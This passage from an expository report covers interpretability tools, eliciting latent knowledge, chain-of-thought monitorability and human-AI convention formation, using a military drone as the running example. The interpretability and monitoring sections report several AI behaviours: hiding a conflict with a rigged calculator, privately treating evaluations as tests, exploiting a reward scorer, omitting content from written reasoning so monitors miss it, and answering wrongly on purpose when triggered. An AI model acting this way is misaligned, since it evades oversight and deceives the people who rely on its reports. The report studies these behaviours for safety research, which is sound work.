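Training reduces the error of this approximation and penalises the use of many directions at once. In the example, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions and describe a village as 1 × d₁. People or a language model then look at the inputs that most activate each direction, or feature, and give it a label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active on words like "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Such features help reviewers find suspicious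 transcripts, but the label is a person's summary of some examples and could mislead in the same way as "sentiment neuron".

The features also leave out much of what a model uses, so a list of them can look complete when it isn't. Researchers can test this by replacing one layer's activity in a language model with an autoencoder's approximation of it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, this usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

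Defenders can reply that the features are simple enough to follow through a calculation, and that an autoencoder has little capacity to invent content. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire instead rejects the premise, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing units, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of that layer's units.

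Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, anchors would be much easier to build, because an engineer could attach a word to a unit the network already has. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites another Goodfire result, in which pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a language model's error measure by only 2.9%. But nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these findings hold for the labs' unpublished architectures. An average can also hide a rare failure. If 1% of a drone's images show villages and pruning doubles the error on those images alone, the average error rises by about 1%.

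### Turning activity into text

Some newer tools describe a network's activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser V receives the activity h at one point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstructor R receives only this description and tries to rebuild h. The researchers train both to reduce the average value of

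‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The score is the share of variation in the activity that R recovers from the words. It is 0 if R does no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 if R rebuilds the activity exactly. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

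Auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, they gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it used the calculator. The auditors checked this with an attribution graph, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features on an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92, as the descriptions implied.

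The tool's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 was treating some situations as tests without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real programming work. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

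Nobody can directly observe what the model takes a situation to be, so the researchers tested these readings by changing the situation and checking that the readings changed as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. Adding a concept vector for "being tested" to the model's activity raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The readings therefore seem to track something real, but they don't give a probability. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they also showed less suspicion than the model's own written output.

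The main failure is confabulation, in which the tool writes specific things that are false. It described one passage on Korean historical records as referring to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage doesn't mention. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers say that the tool is more reliable on themes than on details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. The advice is sensible, but they measured these error rates on claims about the text given to the model, which anyone can check against that text. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning could be higher or lower.

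They also compared tools on a practical task, giving AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the text tool could identify this exploitation as the cause of the model's habits without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting the scoring system. The choice of layer also mattered, because a text tool trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual habits but not their cause.

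A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a small change in a middle layer would make more likely later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results in which a version that ignores the noisiest parts of this estimate more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Because the lens is a single linear calculation at each layer, it is less able to add information that the layer doesn't contain, but it produces only individual words, not sentences.

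### Whether the system uses the information

A probe could read "village" from a drone's network correctly 99% of the time even if the network does not use this information to choose its routes. The network may have learned to recognise villages because that helped with some other part of its training. In that case, an order attached to this information would have no effect.

Researchers can test this by changing the network's activity. For example, the commander's coarse model might be that the drone detours if a village is ahead and the rule is in force. The researchers record one flight towards open fields and another towards a village, both with the rule in force. They then rerun the flight towards the fields, but replace the activity that supposedly means "village" with the corresponding activity from the village flight. The coarse model predicts that the drone will now detour, even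 though only fields are ahead. If it flies straight on, either the network doesn't use this activity to choose its route, or it has another copy of the information elsewhere.

This extends the soundness condition to interventions. Let I be a change to the network's activity, J the matching change to the coarse description, and φ, F and G the abstraction map, the real step and the coarse prediction, as before. The translation is a causal abstraction if

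φ(F(I(s))) = G(J(φ(s)))

for every state s and every such change. Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this into a practical score, the share of swaps in which the network does what the coarse model predicts. If the drone behaves as predicted in 92 of 100 swaps, the score is 92%. The pairs should include some in which the coarse model predicts no change, or a network that makes a detour after any disturbance could score well.

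Othello-GPT passed a test of this kind. Li and colleagues altered its activity until their probes classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It made about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the alteration. The result also held for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the model can't simply have memorized similar positions.

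Results from larger models are less clear. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text tool indicated a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both the original and edited descriptions into activity. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activity, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. But Opus 4.6 kept its old rhyme when they replaced its activity with the edited reconstruction, although the same method worked on Haiku 3.5. The plan in Opus 4.6 may depend mainly on another layer or on several tokens at once, or the reconstruction may be too rough, and the failed replacement doesn't show which.

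A successful edit can also mislead, since adding anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely. The researchers therefore tried an edit that didn't name the result. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and seemed impossible to reproduce on the public version of the model.

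According to Méloux and colleagues, causal analyses are among the methods that can give convincing results on random networks. Researchers who try enough translations may find one that passes by luck, so they should choose a translation first and then test it on new cases.

### Ontology identification

Causal tests show that a piece of internal activity affects a decision, but a person still has to interpret that activity. Probes get their meaning from human labels, which are sometimes wrong.

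*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the predictor's internal state could still contain the information that the diamond was gone. The owners want a second program, the reporter, to read that state and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases that people have labelled after watching the video.

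Training can produce either a direct translator, which finds and reports the information about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people label all 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters match every label, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. If the thief's trick fools the labellers in 10 cases, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. Training would therefore favour the reporter that repeats people's mistakes, and more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

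The difficulty is greatest when the predictor doesn't describe the world in human terms. People think of the diamond as an object with a location, but the predictor may use quantities that match no object people recognise. The report calls the task of finding human concepts within such a model ontology identification. If those concepts correspond to the model's quantities in a complicated way, the direct translator has to be a complicated program, and a preference for simple reporters could select the human simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising slow reporters and ones that give inconsistent answers, among other remedies, but for each they found a possible case in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

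A drone team could run into the same problem with camouflage. Suppose people label daylight photographs, and nets make one village look like woodland. The drone's heat sensor may give its network enough information to detect the houses. But a probe trained on the labels may learn to report what a person would see in the photograph, in which case it would report woodland.

Some experiments are encouraging. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained open language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes on labeled questions without "Bob" and applied them to questions with it. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. The labels helped the probes find knowledge that was missing from the models' answers. These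 models were much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The hidden answers were also in ordinary human terms, so the experiment didn't test an unfamiliar ontology.

Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem because nobody labels what an activity means. But the verbaliser is first trained on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote by reading the text and guessing what a language model would be processing, so it might learn to write what seems plausible to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could add inferences, and that a network may contain information that can't be expressed in words at all.

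### Whether different systems converge on the same concepts

Ontology identification would be easier if every capable learner learned much the same concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. A litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but a distant observer can learn little about it beyond a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth suggests that most of the world can be summarised in a similar way, and that people and machines will both tend to discover these summaries.

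Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that translation is possible under certain conditions. To illustrate the exact version of their result, let X₁ and X₂ be photographs of two parts of the same place. Let Λ be the human concept, here whether the place is a village, and suppose either photograph alone is enough to determine it. Let Γ be whatever in the drone's model accounts for everything the photographs have in common, so that anyone who knows Γ learns nothing more about one photograph from the other. Then Γ determines Λ.

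This is because the photographs are independent once the value of Γ is fixed, so anything calculated from X₁ is then independent of anything calculated from X₂. But Λ can be calculated from either one, so Λ must then be independent of itself. This is possible only if Λ has just one value once Γ is fixed.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't help find it. It also applies only to concepts that show up in separate parts of the world. A single photograph may identify a village, but whether something is "suspicious" depends on context and purpose. A network trained for reward may also never learn a Γ that accounts for everything its images have in common.

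In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can inflate the similarity scores between models. One common score compares all the similarities between examples in one model with those in the other. It should be zero for two unrelated layers, but it is roughly d/n, where d is the number of units in each layer and n is the number of examples. With 100 units and 1,000 pictures, unrelated layers score about 0.1, and wider layers score more. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every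 layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples in one model, so that a picture of a lizard might be paired with the caption for a bridge. They repeated the comparison many times and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling usually produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours (the few examples closest to a given one) remained. Chance has little effect on this measure. With 1,000 examples and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models share about 10/999, or 1%, of their neighbours, however wide their layers are.

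Two networks may therefore agree that a hamlet is most like a village but disagree about how either relates to a factory or a wood. Muttenthaler's vision models similarly matched people better on fine similarities than on broad categories. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also report that, after calibration, agreement about neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in overall similarity largely disappears. They conclude that researchers have disagreed partly because they used different criteria for a match.

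*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. In its comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, and training lowered it to 0.612. Much of the raw similarity must therefore come from the models' common architecture. The paper proposes that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently with them, as mammals with similar early vision can behave very differently. If so, engineers might be able to reuse an anchor for "village" in a new model, but they would have to retest what that model does with it.

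Even perfect similarity between two networks wouldn't settle what their states mean. Suppose a state becomes active for villages and, at dusk, for industrial estates. It might represent villages and be wrong at dusk, or it might correctly represent "village, or industrial estate at dusk". Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such readings the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, because both readings would remain possible even if two networks shared the state exactly. The paper suggests studying what a system uses its representations for, which is closer to a causal test than to a similarity score.

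The evidence for convergence is good enough to make human concepts a sensible starting point for a search, but not to justify assuming that a model contains a given concept. Most of it comes from comparing models with other models, so it is of little use in judging whether models are converging on people's concepts.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in words that people can read without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring these steps a promising way to notice when a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The steps are useful only if a model needs to write down the important parts of its reasoning and does so.

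Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

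In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text tend to be better at reasoning without writing the steps down, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to rely on as models improve.

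Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes translating internal activity more urgent. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how a network works, built from interpretable parts. It now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months, along with descriptions of models at different levels of abstraction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

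Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that turn a network's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A drone team could use such a tool in the same way, to notice if the network starts to confuse the village with woodland.

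## Do people and AI models come to share terms when they work together?

Researchers can test whether a model can share a vocabulary with a person without reading the model's internal states. They can give the two a task that requires shared terms and observe what each calls things.

Experiments usually use a repeated reference game. One partner, the director, describes objects that have no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, picks them out. Many experiments use tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. The same tangram can look like a dancer to one person and a bird to another. The objects reappear over several rounds, so the partners can reuse descriptions that worked. A human pair might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end with "the dinosaur".

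As human pairs work together, they typically shorten their descriptions, keep to the same words, and make fewer mistakes. Researchers look for all three changes because a pair might also shorten its messages out of carelessness or repeat words by rote.

Not everyone settles on consistent terms. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) recorded 200 games with human speakers and excluded 35.5% of the speakers because they kept changing their descriptions. Some apparently thought the rules required it. The study's human standard therefore comes from people who understood the game.

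### Matching baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested every combination of person and machine in a matching task. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text.) One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them by text chat. The other, the matcher, saw the same baskets plus a few extras and had to put the right 12 in the director's order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and both partners could write as much as they liked. The AI model was GPT-5.2, with the whole conversation in its input and its reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly.

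| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Human pairs finished above 90%. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round and completed the experiment with two errors in 28 minutes, compared with an average of about an hour.

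When GPT-5.2 was the director, it started well and then became steadily harder to work with. For two rounds, one person asked about the band, the rings and a possible zigzag to work out which of two similar buckets GPT-5.2 was describing, and chose correctly both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead of the bucket, so the person's work was wasted.

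Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to GPT-5.2 describing baskets in the wrong order. When this happens, a matcher who understands "cat's head" perfectly still puts the wrong basket in that position, and the pair is marked wrong. The model has lost track of the task, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the pair failed to share terms. But GPT-5.2's vocabulary also drifted. In the third and fourth rounds, its descriptions shared fewer and fewer words with those of the round before, even though the baskets hadn't changed.

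Pairs in which a person directed an AI model needed more messages than any other kind of pair, and the person did most of the adapting. In one game, GPT-5.2 asked whether a rabbit-shaped basket had little feet. The director started mentioning the feet, stopped mentioning the rabbit's red eyes, and by the last round wrote only "9 is the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed this but mentioned the red eyes again. People rated how well their partner adapted at about 4.7 out of 5 when the partner was a person and 2.7 when it was GPT-5.2.

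Zeng and colleagues also ran a small follow-up with pairs of AI models. With reasoning set to low, medium or high, two copies of GPT-5.2 scored 92%, 92% and 100% in the fourth round, compared with an average of 77% without reasoning. This suggests that some of the decline came from running the model without reasoning. But there were at most two games per condition, and one misplaced basket changes a game's score by 8.3 points, so the three levels differ by a single basket. Mistakes within a game also tend to cluster, since a director that loses its place can get several baskets wrong at once. The runs show that GPT-5.2 with reasoning can stay accurate for four rounds, but they are too few to establish how reliably it does so or which level is best.

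Reasoning didn't make the messages reliably shorter. The pair with medium reasoning used 1,287 words in the first round and 1,467 in the last. The follow-up didn't include any pairs of a person and the reasoning version, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have prevented the steepest fall in the table.

### How people came to use the machine's item numbers

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people adopted terms from the model's controls. Unlike "rabbit's feet", these were probably not terms a person would have chosen.

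Forty people each solved a series of block puzzles with GPT-4.1. A Helper saw a pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to build it from 24 pieces, many of them alike. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half of the games, the Helper could also see the Worker's progress. Only the arrangement of the four pieces changed over four puzzles, so a pair that agreed on names for the pieces could have reused those names every time.

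Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without one. Accuracy didn't improve significantly from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view, but human Helpers who could see the board became more efficient, using fewer words as they went on.

To move a piece, GPT-4.1 had to issue a command containing the piece's number and its coordinates on the grid. The numbers also ended up in its chat messages, in phrases like "(ID 10) at position (1, 0)". People could learn the numbers only from these messages, but many started using them, especially when they couldn't see the board. One typed "put ID0 on 0,0".

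This is a shared convention, and a sensible one for a person who doubts that the machine will understand "the spiral". But it was the person who adapted, by adopting the machine's level of description and translating "spiral" into a number, which they had to remember or look up for the next puzzle. Some people asked GPT-4.1 to list the pieces and their numbers. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions alongside the numbers, so its partner had no less to read.

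Numbers also remove a safeguard. If a commander orders a drone to avoid "the village by the river" and there are two, the drone's software can detect the ambiguity. If the commander mistypes one digit of a coordinate, the software receives a valid order to avoid an empty field. The puzzle's designers could have kept the numbers out of the chat, so the convention of using them was largely a product of the interface.

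The pairs in this study asked for and made fewer corrections without a shared view of the board than with one, whereas human partners who can't see each other's work usually talk more to make up for it. One reason is probably that asking didn't help. A person who had placed a piece asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", and it replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next step. In another game, a person had to tell it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and then had to repeat the correction for the same piece in the next puzzle.

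### Why two copies of a model do better than a mixed pair

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models did better than pairs of a person and a model. The mixed pairs' worse results therefore can't be explained simply by models being unable to form conventions. The study used GPT-5 with low reasoning in October 2025. Each pair had to identify ten tangrams five times over, with the partners taking turns as director and matcher. For each tangram, the director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw the right answer.

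| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies began little better than the mixed pairs and learned to perform almost perfectly, but their descriptions never got shorter. Human pairs used analogies such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions, while the pairs of GPT-5 copies did so in 5% and mostly listed shapes and angles.

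Jones and colleagues then tested whether style was the whole problem. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In mixed games, its descriptions were about as long as human ones, and 59% of its partners took it for a person. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below that of human pairs, and partners still reused less of each other's wording than human pairs did. When two copies of GPT-5 played together with the same instructions, they were brief and accurate.

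The researchers suggest that partners need to represent the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of one model do this automatically, so "leaping dancer" will probably pick out the same tangram for both, whether or not a person would see a dancer there. A mismatch between a person and a model would then be a problem of representational alignment, which a change of tone wouldn't solve.

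Zeng's follow-up fits this explanation. Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 all did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, finishing the fourth round with between 8% and 63% of the baskets right. Each combination played only one or two games, though, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Mixed pairs sometimes succeed. In the human games that Hua and colleagues recorded, the listener was GPT-4o, though the speakers didn't know it. The speakers who kept their wording consistent still grew briefer and more successful. The listener chose from only four everyday items at a time, such as a dustpan, which the speaker described without using their names. Both partners already had concepts for these items. Mixed pairs seem to have more trouble when they must first agree on what they are looking at.

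Even identical models may succeed together without agreeing on terms with each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with high reasoning play a tangram game, and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in almost all.

To test whether a pair's shared wording depended on its history, the researchers built artificial pairs by combining one partner's side of a round with the other side of a similar round from a different game, about the same figure. If two partners had agreed to call a figure "the batman", that term should not be shared when one of them is paired with a stranger. For people, the odds that a message contained shared wording were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For the agents, there was no significant difference, with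 about 98% of messages containing shared wording in both.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The agents' messages averaged about 59 tokens, against 7 for people, and two long descriptions of the same green crown will nearly always share some words. Real pairs scored 98%, which left them hardly any room to score higher than artificial ones. The length of the descriptions is better evidence. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents also had fewer chances to settle on a name, because each figure came up fewer than two times per game on average, compared with about four for people. Nothing in the game rewarded brevity, either.

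Other tests of models from 2025 and before had similar results. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell had pairs of five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, play a tangram game. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the models did not form conventions the way people did. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) report that pairs of the older GPT-4o solved a tangram task only 34% of the time. In this and three other tasks, unsuccessful pairs tended to keep repeating an approach that hadn't worked. Adding instructions aimed at such failures raised the average success rate over the four tasks from 60.5% to 70.5%.

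### How often models ask

A person told to fetch "the jacket" from a room full of jackets will ask which one, but language models usually pick one without asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether such a question was ambiguous, most models were right 60% to 80% of the time. But even the models that requested clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases when they were simply given the question.

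Most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so telling them to ask whenever they judged a question ambiguous would have led to many pointless queries for their users.

Newer models ask for clarification more often, though the rate does not rise with every release. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) replayed moments from their block puzzle to three models as pictures. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well aimed, since it asked twice as often at moments when the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece.

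The researchers also had each model spread its confidence over all the available pieces, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to piece i. H is zero if the model puts everything on one piece, and grows as it spreads its bets. It rose as instructions got vaguer, as it should. But when the researchers filled the board with pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and H barely changed.

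For example, suppose a model gives the correct pink spiral a probability of 0.9 and a similar one 0.1. The entropy is H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. If the model confuses the two spirals and reverses the probabilities, H is still 0.33. A rule for asking questions when H is high will therefore treat both cases alike, though the model is right in the first and wrong in the second. The models often switched to a look-alike in this way and stayed almost as confident. Supporters of negotiation recommend asking a question only when it is worth the delay, which requires a better estimate of the risk than H provides.

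If the machine doesn't ask, its partner has to notice the mistake. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked what they would do next. The Worker in these exchanges was right only 36% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
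| The same, with doubt expressed on some wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when H was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

The Worker's original messages were useless for detecting errors, partly because they often repeated the Helper's vague words. "I've placed the pink piece" sounds like agreement but doesn't show which pink piece the Worker placed. Describing the piece the Worker had chosen helped a good deal, and any model could do that without knowing whether its choice was right.

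Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong moves, which no deployed model could do. When the doubts were based on the model's own uncertainty, people rejected more of the right moves and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Participants judged recordings and couldn't correct anything, so the study doesn't show how a real exchange would have continued.

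### Training models to be brief and understood

Training gives models little incentive to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to use fewer words. In simulated games, the model wrote four descriptions of each picture, and another model guessed which picture each one described. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer the shortest description that had worked over every longer one and every one that had failed.

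Suppose the descriptions have 12, 7, 5 and 3 words, and the listener misunderstands only the last. The model learns to prefer the 5-word description to the other three because it is the shortest one the listener understood. The earlier rounds are part of the model's input, so a phrase that was too short to be understood in the first round may be enough in the fourth.

The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The training had to reward both success and brevity. A model rewarded only for success wrote messages that got 7% longer over the game, and one rewarded only for brevity left a simulated listener guessing almost at random.

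Hua and colleagues searched 2,000 television scripts for examples of characters mentioning something again in fewer words, then trained models to prefer the shorter phrase on later mentions. They also trained the models not to use the short phrase the first time, since a partner hearing "the patio" for the first time won't know which patio is meant. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% in a game with another model as the listener.

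Researchers can also train a system to decide when to ask questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a small program, trained by reinforcement learning, that decides when a language model should ask another question. The language model itself is left unchanged. The program chose the right number of questions more often than systems trained with two other methods.

### Which failures persist

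Long-windedness now seems to depend on training and instructions, since either can remove it. Some wrong choices also came from misreading the pictures of the puzzle. When Poelitz and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%. GPT-5.5's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, so the problem with pictures may be disappearing, but it still chose the wrong piece about a third of the time.

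It is harder to tell why agents lose track over a long game. Zeng's follow-up suggests that reasoning helps, but Wang's agents used high reasoning and still failed more often in later rounds. The two results don't contradict each other, because Wang's agents played a different game and used an earlier model, but they make it unlikely that turning on reasoning fully solves the problem.

The least explained failure is the low accuracy of mixed pairs after GPT-5 had been told to write like a person. Vaduguru's results show that a model can learn to lead a person to shorter terms, but the person in those games only clicked on one of four pictures. The games didn't test whether the model would adopt a name the person proposed, a task on which GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 did badly. Nobody has yet reported testing models trained this way in a conversation where both partners can propose, question and correct.

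The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5, and the experiments with live human partners used GPT-5.2 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Whichever model a drone uses, a display marking the building that its software has matched to "the ruined mill" would let the commander catch a wrong match even if the software doesn't prompt for clarification.

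## Does a shared vocabulary or mental model make teams perform better?

A human-machine team can use the same terms and still perform badly. Supporters of shared terms make three claims about performance that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that teams with a shared mental model tend to perform better. A stronger claim is that giving a team a shared mental model improves its performance. The strongest adds that an explicit vocabulary, such as an ontology, is a good way to do this. There is much less evidence for the two stronger claims than for the weakest.

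Team members share a mental model when they understand the task and the team in compatible ways, so they can predict what one another will do. A commander who knows that the drone always climbs before turning for home has part of such a model, even without a word for the manoeuvre.

### What studies of human teams found

Most of the evidence comes from all-human teams. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a combat flight simulator. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related to each other, and an algorithm calculated how similar the two partners' ratings were. Pairs with more similar ratings later worked together better and performed better. How well the partners worked together accounted for the whole link between similar ratings and performance,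 which fits the theory that shared models help by making coordination easier.

In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,363 teams. The average correlation between sharing a mental model and performing well was 0.29, or 0.33 after they corrected for measurement error. One of the studies, probably Mathieu's, had 56 teams and a correlation of only 0.14.

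A correlation of 0.33 is moderate. If both scores follow a joint bell curve, the chance that a team with above-average sharing also performs above average is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.33 this is about 61%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a larger analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, covered 65 studies of "team cognition". The term includes both knowledge that members share and knowledge divided among them, where the team knows whom to ask.

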